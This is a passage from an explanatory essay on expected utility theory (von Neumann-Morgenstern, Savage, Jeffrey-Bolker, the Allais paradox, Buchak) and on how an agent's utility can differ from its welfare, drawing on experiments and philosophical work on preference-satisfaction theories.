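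The same construction shows why the numbers are almost unique. Let v be any other utility function whose averages represent her preferences. She is indifferent between walking and an 80% chance of running, so v(walk) = 0.8v(run) + 0.2v(limp) = v(limp) + 0.8[v(run) − v(limp)]. The same reasoning gives v(x) = v(limp) + u(x)[v(run) − v(limp)] for every world x. Once we choose numbers for the best and worst worlds, her preferences determine all the others.

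The theorem also gives a reason for averaging that does not depend on repetition. An older argument relies on the law of large numbers. Over many independent plays of the same gamble, the average gain per play will very probably be close to the expected value of one play. But people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and their gambles are often not independent. A failed course of antibiotics makes the next one more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria have spread. If the patient accepts the four axioms, she has to rank her options by expected utility even if she has the operation only once.

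### Which features of the numbers have meaning

The patient's utilities for running, walking and limping are 1, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 100 and 20. Squaring gives 1, 0.64 and 0. All three sets of numbers keep the worlds in order, but they do not all agree about gambles:

| Utilities | Running | Walking | Limping | 70% chance of running, otherwise limping | Higher expected utility |
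|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.70 | Walking |
| Rescaled | 120 | 100 | 20 | 90 | Walking |
| Squared | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.70 | The gamble |

Because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, multiplying every utility by 100 and adding 20 does the same to every expected utility, so the rescaled numbers preserve her preference. Squaring the utilities moves the middle number closer to the bottom one relative to the top one, and the gamble then has the higher expected utility.

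The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these scales to temperature scales. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which changes the unit and the zero. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps between these temperatures are the same size on either scale, so their equality is a fact about the weather. The claim that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10 is not, because it depends on the scale, and 68 is not twice 50.

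Similarly, the patient's utility for walking is 80% of her utility for running on the first scale but 83% on the second, so nothing follows from either percentage. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The gap between limping and walking is four times the gap between walking and running on the first scale (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and on the second (80 ÷ 20).

This ratio is a rate of exchange between chances. Suppose a surgeon can alter an operation by moving one percentage point of probability from walking to limping and some from walking to running. The patient is indifferent to the change if he moves four points to running, and prefers the altered operation if he moves five. Independence makes this rate the same whatever the operation's other probabilities are. In general, if the gap between worlds a and b is k times the gap between c and d, moving one point of probability from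 b to a is worth as much to her as moving k points from d to c.

So the sizes of the gaps had no meaning when she could only rank worlds, but now they describe which gambles she would take, and only that. Without another argument, we can't conclude that getting from limping to walking would do her four times as much good as getting from walking to running, or that she feels four times as strongly about it.

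### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. But a cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelette has not been told the probability that the egg is rotten. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers cases like hers. He replaced gambles with acts, which he defined as functions from states of the world to outcomes. Adding the egg is an act that yields a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out yields a small omelette in both states.

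Savage derived the agent's probabilities from her preferences between bets. Suppose the cook prefers £100 to nothing. If she would rather win £100 if the egg is fresh than if a coin lands heads, she considers a fresh egg more likely than heads. If she is indifferent between the two bets, she considers the events equally likely. One of Savage's axioms requires that her choice not depend on the prize, so she must choose the same bet if the prize is a bicycle. Another, the sure-thing principle, serves as his version of the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event does not occur, her preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does.

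Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. The agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, calculated from these two functions.

Savage's result requires that, for every outcome, there is an act that produces it in every state. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected to this assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, there must be an act that would bring it about even in a state where a meteor wipes out humanity. The agent must rank such acts although nobody could perform them.

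Savage's theorem also faces a counterexample that does not arise when the probabilities are given. Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each white or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on white, and would also rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that white has a probability below one third. The second implies that it has a probability above one third, since yellow is in both bets, so no probability function fits both preferences. They seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds, and a single probability for each event cannot represent that.

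### Jeffrey and Bolker: utilities for sets of worlds

Richard Jeffrey objected to separating acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, which Ethan Bolker axiomatised in the 1960s, an agent has preferences among propositions, and every proposition has a probability and a utility. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that a proposition can be treated as the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, "I have a refreshing swim with friends" is the set of worlds in which the speaker has that swim, including some in which she gets cramp.

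The utility of a proposition is the average of the utilities of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. If the swimmer has a 10% chance of cramp, and the swim has a utility of 10 without cramp and −20 with it, its overall utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The utility of "I swim and get cramp" is also an average, because she might or might not drown. Bolker assumed that every proposition can be divided further. His theorem therefore covers sets of worlds, but never a set with only one member, so the utility of every proposition it covers depends partly on the agent's beliefs about what might follow.

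Jeffrey interpreted a proposition's utility as its news value, meaning how pleased or disappointed the agent would be to learn that it was true. He gave a utility of zero to a proposition that is certain to be true, because it is no news.

This approach avoids artificial gambles. The earlier theorems may require an agent to rank a gamble in which tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot determine the weather, so she has to imagine a world where it could. Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what. She never combines prospects at arbitrary probabilities, so Bolker did not need the independence axiom. His averaging axiom requires only that if she prefers A to B, and the two cannot both be true, she ranks "A or B" between them.

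In exchange, her preferences determine the numbers less tightly. Suppose three propositions, of which exactly one is true, have the probabilities and utilities in the columns headed "First pair":

| Proposition | Probability, first pair | Utility, first pair | Probability, second pair | Utility, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Neutral news | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
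| Bad news | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

A fractional linear transformation turns the first pair into the second, replacing each probability P with P(1 + U/2) and each utility U with U/(1 + U/2). Both pairs rank the three propositions, and any combination of them joined by "or", in the same order. For example, "good or neutral" has a utility of 1/3 in the first pair and 2/7 in the second, so it ranks between good news and neutral news in both. Yet good and bad news are equally likely in the first pair, while good news is three times as likely as bad news in the second. The utility gap from neutral to good is the same size as the gap from bad to neutral in the first pair, but a third as large in the second.

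The patient's rate of exchange therefore depended on which gambles she could rank. Someone had to be able to offer her an operation with one percentage point of probability moved from walking to limping and four moved from walking to running, with everything else held fixed. Without such offers, the same preferences can be explained by either a stronger belief in good news or a higher utility for it. There are two ways to restore the tighter result. If the utilities have no upper or lower limit, Bolker's theorem fixes the probabilities completely and the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. James Joyce (1999) showed that one can also take comparisons of likelihood as given, alongside preferences, instead of deriving them from preferences.

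Jeffrey's utilities can also rank acts differently from Savage's. Broome uses the case of twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily without knowing what the other will do. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each is 90% sure of acting as her twin does. In Jeffrey's theory, the news that she will be nice is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the news that she will be nasty is worth only 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. But her act has no effect on her twin's, and she gets more by being nasty whatever her twin does, so Savage's theory ranks being nasty higher. Broome accepts that this may count against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but he thinks it survives as a theory of how good it would be for a proposition to be true.

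### The Allais paradox

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that no utility function can accommodate if the agent chooses as many people say they would. One way to present them is as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
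| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Many choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D, reasoning that a 10% chance is nearly the same as an 11% chance but D's prize is much larger.

If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

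0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

This is the opposite of the earlier inequality. The contradiction does not depend on how much she values money. If we set u(0) at 0 and u(500) at 1, her first choice implies that u(100) is above 10/11, and her second implies that it is below 10/11.

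The table shows where she departs from independence. A and B have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Changing the shared prize from 100 million to nothing should therefore not affect her choice, but it does.

Allais had a second example, now called the common-ratio effect. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 version, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is a one-in-four chance of facing the first. If u($0) is 0 and u($4,000) is 1, the first preference requires u($3,000) to be above 0.8, while the second requires it to be below 0.8.

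According to Mongin (2017), Allais meant his example as an argument about what it is rational to prefer, and only from the late 1970s did decision theorists generally treat it as empirical evidence against independence. A reflective person who stands by A and D after seeing the table is a problem for independence as a requirement of rationality, even if such people are rare, but how common they are matters when the paradox is used as a claim about how people behave.

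### How often people choose this way

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". They counted it as present when significantly more participants chose A and D than chose the reverse pattern, B and C. The paradox appeared in 38 of the 81 experiments (46.9%), did not appear in 27, and was reversed in 16, according to their companion paper, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022).

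Individual experiments vary widely. The accepted manuscript of the review includes results from Conlisk (1989), from Huck and Müller (2012), who tested a representative sample of the Dutch public, and from Baillon and colleagues (2016):

| Experiment | People | Consistent with expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
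| Conlisk, imaginary millions in three stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, small real prizes | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues found the Allais pattern more often when the prizes were imaginary and large, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when people were shown each option as a simple list of probabilities. When Conlisk split the gambles into stages without changing the overall probabilities, the Allais pattern became about a quarter as common and the reverse pattern more than twice as common.

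The last row of the table has a different explanation. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, and Allais assigned ten of those points to the top prize and only one to zero. This is why the chances in C and D look so similar. When experimenters divide the probability about evenly, the reverse pattern tends to become more common than the original. Both patterns violate independence and so contradict expected utility theory, but the reversal counts against the idea that people are simply drawn to certainty.

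The common-ratio effect is more frequent. Blavatskyy and colleagues found it in 85 of the 143 experimental designs (59.4%) they took from 39 articles, no effect in 43, and the reverse effect in 15.

Random errors may explain some of this. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, with u($3,000) at 0.84, but sometimes makes random errors when choosing. In the first choice, the sure $3,000 leads by 0.04 (0.84 to 0.80). In the second, where every chance is a quarter as large, the $3,000 option leads by only 0.01 (0.21 to 0.20). Errors of the same size will reverse her second choice more often than her first, so across many trials she will show the common-ratio pattern more often than its reverse, even though her preferences satisfy independence.

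To get around this, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 participants for valuations instead of choices. In effect, they asked how large the smaller prize would have to be to make the two options equally good to the participant, once with the original chances and once with the reduced ones. Someone who satisfies independence gives the same answer both times, apart from error. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

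Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute this in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They show that noise can distort valuations too, and that under some common assumptions about errors, a very wide range of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. They prefer a stricter test of choices, in which the effect is present only if more than half choose the safer option in the first pair and more than half choose the riskier option in the second. The error-prone agent above would not show the effect by this test, because errors bring her choices closer to an even split but not past it. By the same test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse.

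The stricter test is clearly better for one person who answers repeatedly, but its advantage is less certain for a group. If 60 people slightly favour the safe option and 40 strongly favour the risky one, reducing all the chances will make the 60 waver before the 40 do, and the majority can switch through error alone. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, the test detects the effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute this low rate partly to the choice of questions, because earlier experimenters had mostly used prizes and probabilities from the range where the effect is strongest. The 41% therefore applies to the questions researchers have chosen to ask, and should not be read as the share of people, or of everyday risky choices, that violate independence.

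### Keeping or dropping independence

Savage and Howard Raiffa thought that the Allais preferences were irrational. One argument for their view splits the second choice of someone with the common-ratio preferences into two stages. She first has a 25% chance of going on, and if she does, she chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Beforehand, she plans to go for the $4,000, since she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Once she gets through, she prefers the certain $3,000, so she abandons her plan even though she had allowed for everything that happened. She could keep to the plan, but then a risk that is already over would lead her to choose an option she now likes less. In 1988 Peter Hammond proved more generally that an agent who does not maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or take account of something besides the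 consequences still open to her.

Defenders of the Allais preferences can accept the second alternative, or argue that wanting to avoid a bad result is a reasonable attitude to a gamble as a whole. (A further response keeps expected utility and describes the outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing.)

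Lara Buchak's 2013 theory drops the independence axiom. It adds to the agent's utilities and probabilities a function r, which represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus a term for each better outcome. That term is the gain in utility over the next outcome down, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent discounts chances of improvement and is cautious.

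Let the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let r(p) = p². A has a value of 0.5 and B has a value of 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5, or about 0.495, so she chooses A. C has a value of 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006, and D has a value of 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, so she chooses D. Both of Allais's choices therefore maximise the same quantity.

This also changes the patient's numbers. She is indifferent between walking and an 80% chance of running, so if she weights chances by r(p) = p², her utility for walking is 0.8² = 0.64. Under simple averaging, this squared number wrongly implied that she would prefer a 70% chance of running to walking. Under Buchak's rule, it correctly ranks walking higher, because a 70% chance of running now has a value of only 0.49. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the 0.8 reflects both her attitude to walking and her attitude to risk,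 while Buchak's theory separates the two.

We could tell the theories apart by offering the patient another choice, between the new operation, with its 50% chance of running, 30% chance of walking and 20% chance of limping, and ordinary surgery with a 72% chance of running. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the new operation, which has an expected utility of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary surgery. If she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², she takes the ordinary surgery, which is worth 0.72², or about 0.52, while the new operation is worth 0.8² × 0.64 + 0.5² × 0.36, or about 0.50.

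## How can an agent's utility differ from its welfare?

Ana has a sum of money that she can keep or give to a stranger. She knows how each choice would affect them both:

| Ana's choice | Ana's welfare | The stranger's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 10 | 2 |
| Give it away | 8 | 9 |

Assume these numbers measure how well each person's life goes, on a shared scale. Ana gives the money away. She has made no mistake, and nobody has pressured her. She prefers the world in which the stranger has the money, so giving has more utility for her, although it leaves her worse off by 2.

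One utility function that could represent her ranking is her own welfare plus k times the stranger's. Keeping the money then has a utility of 10 + 2k and giving it has a utility of 8 + 9k, so she gives whenever k is above 2/7. If she counts the stranger's welfare half as much as her own, the utilities are 11 for keeping and 12.5 for giving. If k is zero, her utility equals her welfare and she keeps the money. But she may give because she promised to, without weighing one person's welfare against another's, and a function that assigns 1 to giving and 0 to keeping represents that preference just as well.

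### What Ana can sacrifice

Ana sacrifices welfare by taking 8 when she could have had 10, but she can't sacrifice utility in the same way. If she turns down one option for the sake of something that matters more to her, she ranks the option she chooses higher, so it has more utility.

In a 2010 LessWrong post, *VNM expected utility theory*, Academian argues that it is a contradiction to say an altruist sacrifices his own von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, so we need another word for what he gives up, such as "welfare". Academian thinks a person's utility and welfare are probably highly correlated, but would not use one to approximate the other.

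Ana can still lose utility. If a thief takes the money on its way to the stranger, the outcome is one she ranks below keeping the money. She can also fail to choose what she ranks highest, for example by handing over the wrong envelope. These are misfortunes or failures, because she doesn't knowingly give up what she prefers for something she cares about more.

Academian also asks what people share when they pool their utilities. A group deciding which charity to fund, for example, could have each member state a utility for each charity, then pick the charity with the highest total. To stop anyone from dominating by "shouting giant numbers", the group can require everyone's numbers to have the same mean and variance over time. A member allowed a wider spread would have more influence over the choice, but she would be no richer or happier, since the money goes to charity. Distributing utility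 in this scheme therefore means distributing power over decisions.

### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), which criticises the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act, distinguishes two motives that a sceptic may treat as one when replying that Ana must get something out of giving, or she wouldn't do it. The sceptic might suggest that she enjoys the stranger's relief so much that she ends up better off.

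Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy when another person's fortunes affect your own welfare. You act from commitment when you choose an act that you believe is worse for you than another available act. If news of torture makes you ill, you feel sympathy. If the news leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen considers acting from sympathy egoistic in one important sense, because a sympathetic person enjoys other people's pleasure and suffers from their pain.

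Suppose losing the money alone would lower Ana's welfare from 10 to 5, and her pleasure in helping raises it by 3, giving the 8 in the table. She feels sympathy, but not enough to make giving the better option for her. If her pleasure raised her welfare by 6 instead, giving would leave her at 11 and she would be making no sacrifice. The sceptic is right that generous people often enjoy giving, but he needs the much stronger claim that their enjoyment always outweighs the welfare they lose by giving. He can't infer this from the mere fact that they give without assuming what he set out to show.

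We could investigate Ana's motives by changing her situation. Suppose she could keep the money and take a pill that made her forget the stranger. If she gives only to spare herself distress, she should accept. Or suppose someone else decided, without consulting her, that she must keep the money. She would welcome this if she gives only to avoid feeling guilty about choosing to keep it, but she would be disappointed if she wants the stranger to have it.

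Sen thought that commitment could lead people to choose against their preferences, and that a single ranking of options was too simple to describe a person. He proposed adding metarankings, or rankings of rankings. For example, Ana might have one ranking based on her own welfare and another that includes her moral commitments. If she thinks it better to act on the second, her metaranking places it above the first.

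Whether Ana acts against her preferences depends on how broadly we define them. If they include everything she cares about, her commitments are part of her ranking, so she chooses the option with the most utility, and her utility differs from her welfare. If they leave out her commitments, her utility may agree with her welfare, but she doesn't choose the option with the most utility. Her welfare from giving is 8 under both definitions. An economist can use either one, but if he assumes both that people always maximise utility and that their utility always agrees with their welfare, he rules out people who, like Ana, choose an option that is worse for them because of a commitment.

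### False beliefs and distant concerns

Utility and welfare can also differ when someone is entirely selfish. A thirsty hiker comes to a stream. Her welfare will be 10 if she drinks and the water is clean, 6 if she walks on thirsty, and 0 if she drinks and the water is contaminated. She cares only about herself, so these numbers are also her utilities. She is 95% sure that the water is clean, so drinking has an expected utility of 9.5, compared with 6 for walking on. She drinks, but the water is contaminated and makes her ill, so her welfare is 0.

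The hiker's utility for each of the three worlds equals her welfare in it. Her false belief affects only the expected utility of drinking, which is high even though drinking is bad for her. The patient who brushes her teeth too hard is in a similar position, since she wouldn't prefer thorough brushing if she knew it was wearing them out.

In other cases, the difference comes from how the agent ranks worlds. A girl whose family has always kept her from school may stop wanting an education, because wanting it only makes her miserable. She may know what school offers and still prefer to stay at home. Philosophers call this adaptation. Many would say she would be better off at school, but that judgement depends on a view about what makes a life go well, since she isn't mistaken about any ordinary fact.

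A preference can also be about something that never affects the agent's life. A voter may prefer that the Republicans win control of the Senate while correctly believing that the result will make no difference to her own interests. If they win, that outcome has more utility for her than the alternative, but she is no better off. This can happen even if she gave nothing up. Derek Parfit described someone who meets a sick stranger, hopes that he will recover, and never hears of him again. If the stranger recovers, her preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how this could improve her life.

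### An experiment with cold water

Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, the pleasure or pain a person feels, from decision utility, which we infer from her choices. To find out whether the two match, researchers have to measure feelings separately from choices.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students at the University of California to hold a hand in cold water on two occasions. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. Nobody told the students that the trials would differ, and the researchers varied which came first. The students recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, it averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the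 long one. During the extra 30 seconds, it fell by about 2.7 points but the water was still unpleasant.

The students then chose which trial to repeat. Someone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short trial, because the long one contained all the same pain and more, but 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one. In a second experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

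Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by how people remember unpleasant episodes. People seem to judge an episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last, and to give little weight to how long it lasted. Using the average ratings, and treating the 60-second mark as the worst moment, the short trial scores about 8.4 and the long trial scores (8.3 + 5.7) ÷ 2 = 7.0, so the long trial seems less bad. The rule also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, five chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

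A later meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), supports the rule. It found that the peak and the end of an experience had a large and robust effect on how people evaluated it afterwards, stronger than the effect of its duration. But this doesn't settle whether the students' choice was a mistake, because the finding is about how people evaluate past experiences.

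Kahneman and colleagues say that choosing the long trial was a mistake. After choosing, most of the students wrongly rated it as causing less discomfort overall. On average they knew that it had lasted longer, but made little use of this knowledge. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Another possible explanation is that the students chose the long trial because they preferred experiences that improve over time. Ariely and Loewenstein list studies in which people showed this preference, including for sequences of payments and holidays. Kahneman and colleagues reply that no student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, but they didn't test this. The students' false ratings are better evidence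 of a mistake, although the students gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

People sometimes choose the option with more pain, even right after experiencing both. This shows that they choose what is worse for them only if the extra pain isn't outweighed by something else that matters to their welfare, such as a less unpleasant memory. The researchers describe a medical version of the problem, in which a doctor could add a few minutes of diminishing pain to a procedure so that the patient remembers it less badly. Most patients would probably refuse if the doctor explained this beforehand, but patients who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. The researchers leave open which preference should count.

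### Choosing what would make you less happy

The students chose badly partly because they relied on their memories. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) avoids this problem by comparing what people would choose with what they expected to make them happier. Both answers draw on the same beliefs, so false beliefs about the consequences can't explain a difference between them.

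The researchers surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people considered two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents were asked both which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose. In other surveys, the researchers asked each person only one of these questions, in case people who were asked both made their second answer match their first.

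Overall, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The results for some of the scenarios, from people who answered both questions, were as follows:

| Choice and respondents | Same option for both | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
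| Sleep or income, students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career, students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| A selective college or a more social one, students | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| An apple or an orange, students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The figures for students leave out those who expected to be equally happy with either option. The researchers included the apple and the orange to check their method, because they expected people to choose whichever fruit they would enjoy more.

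Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain these results. If people made random errors at the same rate on both questions, their answers would differ about as often in one direction as in the other. But in the choice between sleep and income, nearly everyone whose answers differed expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

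Some of the surveys also covered other aspects of life. Among people who expected the same happiness from an option, those who thought it would give them a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status were more likely to choose it. People's own expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of their choices.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may act differently when a real salary is at stake. The surveys also measured predicted happiness, which may differ from the happiness that follows. More importantly, welfare may include more than happiness. A student who chooses a practical career for the control it will give her may think it will make her better off, though less happy. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people don't rank options only by their own expected happiness, but weaker evidence that they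 knowingly choose what is worse for them.

In a later project, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million stated choices from 3,358 people to estimate how much weight people give to each of 126 aspects of well-being. An index that combined the aspects using these weights would probably match choices more closely than happiness does. But because the weights come from choices, a close match would be poor evidence that people choose what is best for them.

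### Could satisfying preferences be what welfare is?

Hedonists can accept all the cases so far. Defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory have to say more, because they hold that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes that person better off. On this theory, a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or know that it has happened.

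According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference contributes to welfare. If every preference counted, Ana would be better off giving the money away, and the welfare figures in the table would be wrong. Nobody could knowingly sacrifice her welfare by doing what she most prefers. The voter's life would go better because of the Senate result, and the hiker would benefit from satisfying her preference for drinking the water. A defender can soften the last conclusion by pointing out that the hiker has a stronger preference for staying healthy, which drinking the water frustrates.

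Most defenders of preference satisfaction theories of welfare restrict which preferences count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions. The first counts a person's actual preferences. The second counts her informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options. The third counts her ideal preferences, which she would have if she knew everything relevant and had unlimited powers of reasoning.

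Fumagalli defends the second version. Accurate information would remove the hiker's preference for drinking, so satisfying that preference need not count as good for her. He thinks the third version goes too far. Its critics object that a person with complete information and unlimited reasoning might be so different from the actual person that her preferences would be a poor guide to what is good for the actual person.

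Both the second and third versions depend on what a person's better-informed self would want for her as she actually is. Suppose that someone who can't tell one wine from another would prefer an expensive Burgundy if she had an expert's palate. The Burgundy isn't necessarily better for her now, because her informed self, knowing that she can't taste the difference, might want her to have the cheap wine and save the money.

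More information makes no difference to Ana, because she already knows what will happen. To agree that she sacrifices her welfare, the theorist needs to count only self-regarding preferences, those about the person's own life. Perhaps Ana would keep the money if she considered only her own life, and on this view that preference determines her welfare. The restriction also excludes the voter's preference, which is about the Senate.

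It is hard to say exactly which preferences are self-regarding. A father wants his daughter to flourish, and a scholar wants people to read her book after she dies. Each preference concerns other people, but is also central to the life of the person who has it. It would be circular to define self-regarding preferences as those that concern what is good for the person who has them, because the theory is itself supposed to be an account of what is good for that person.

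Fumagalli leaves such cases open, so we can't use his defence to determine whether Ana is worse off. He points out that defenders of informed preferences can disagree about them, that many other cases are uncontroversial, and that rival theories of welfare have disputed cases too. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the theory simply because such cases exist.

Restricting the theory to informed, self-regarding preferences also limits what it can show about utility. If welfare does consist in satisfying those preferences, a utility function that represented only them would rank options by how good they are for Ana, with keeping the money first. But the function that represents her whole ranking, and so describes what she chooses, would still rank giving first.

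### Purified preferences

To use informed preferences in practice, economists have to infer them from choices that are often inconsistent. Many behavioural economists try to "purify" these choices by removing the effects of error. They look for latent preferences, those a person would reveal if limited attention, information, reasoning ability or self-control didn't distort her choices.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, argue that there is no general reason to think that such preferences exist. Their target is the assumption that, once we remove the errors, a person's preferences will stay the same from one context to another. They make three criticisms of it:

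1. Psychologists can explain choices without it. If a shopper buys whichever product the shop displays more prominently, it is enough to explain how the display directs her attention and how her attention affects the weight she gives to each feature. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation.
2. Economists who use it define errors as departures from correct reasoning, but they don't describe the reasoning that would produce stable preferences.
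3. Correct reasoning may fail to produce a single ranking. In that case, someone who chooses differently in different contexts need not have made an error.

In one example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He takes the cake when it is displayed prominently, and later regrets it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks we can tell what matters most to Joe, because Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges.

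Infante and colleagues add different details to the story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but he thinks life should have room for spontaneity. On balance, these considerations favour the cake when he is in the cafeteria and the fruit when he is in front of the mirror and not hungry. At the mirror he regrets the cake, but he might equally have regretted having to take the fruit in the cafeteria if he had brought too little money for the cake. Asking Joe which context brings out his real self doesn't help either, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

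Fumagalli replies that economists can identify informed preferences without assuming that everyone has a complete and stable underlying ranking of options. He relies on a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on some irrelevant feature of the situation, they leave the comparison open, unless she has made a demonstrable mistake about her options. For example, the economist can disregard Joe's choice of cake if he misread the label and thinks the cake is sugar-free. But if he takes it because it is at the front of the counter, the economist can't use the method to determine whether cake or fruit is better for him.

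The same method can give a range instead of a single value. Suppose a customer will pay at most £4 for a mug presented one way and at most £6 for the same mug presented another way. Buying it for £3 would make her better off and buying it for £7 would not, but the method can't determine whether buying it for £5 would.

This answers the objection that stable preferences may not exist, but only by giving up the claim that a person's informed preferences always rank her options. Bernheim accepts that his method may not settle much when people's choices are very inconsistent. Fumagalli thinks such cases are rare, and cites experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed them. Those experiments are good evidence that people want to be consistent, but they don't help with Joe, who could become consistent by always choosing the cake or by always choosing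 the fruit.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

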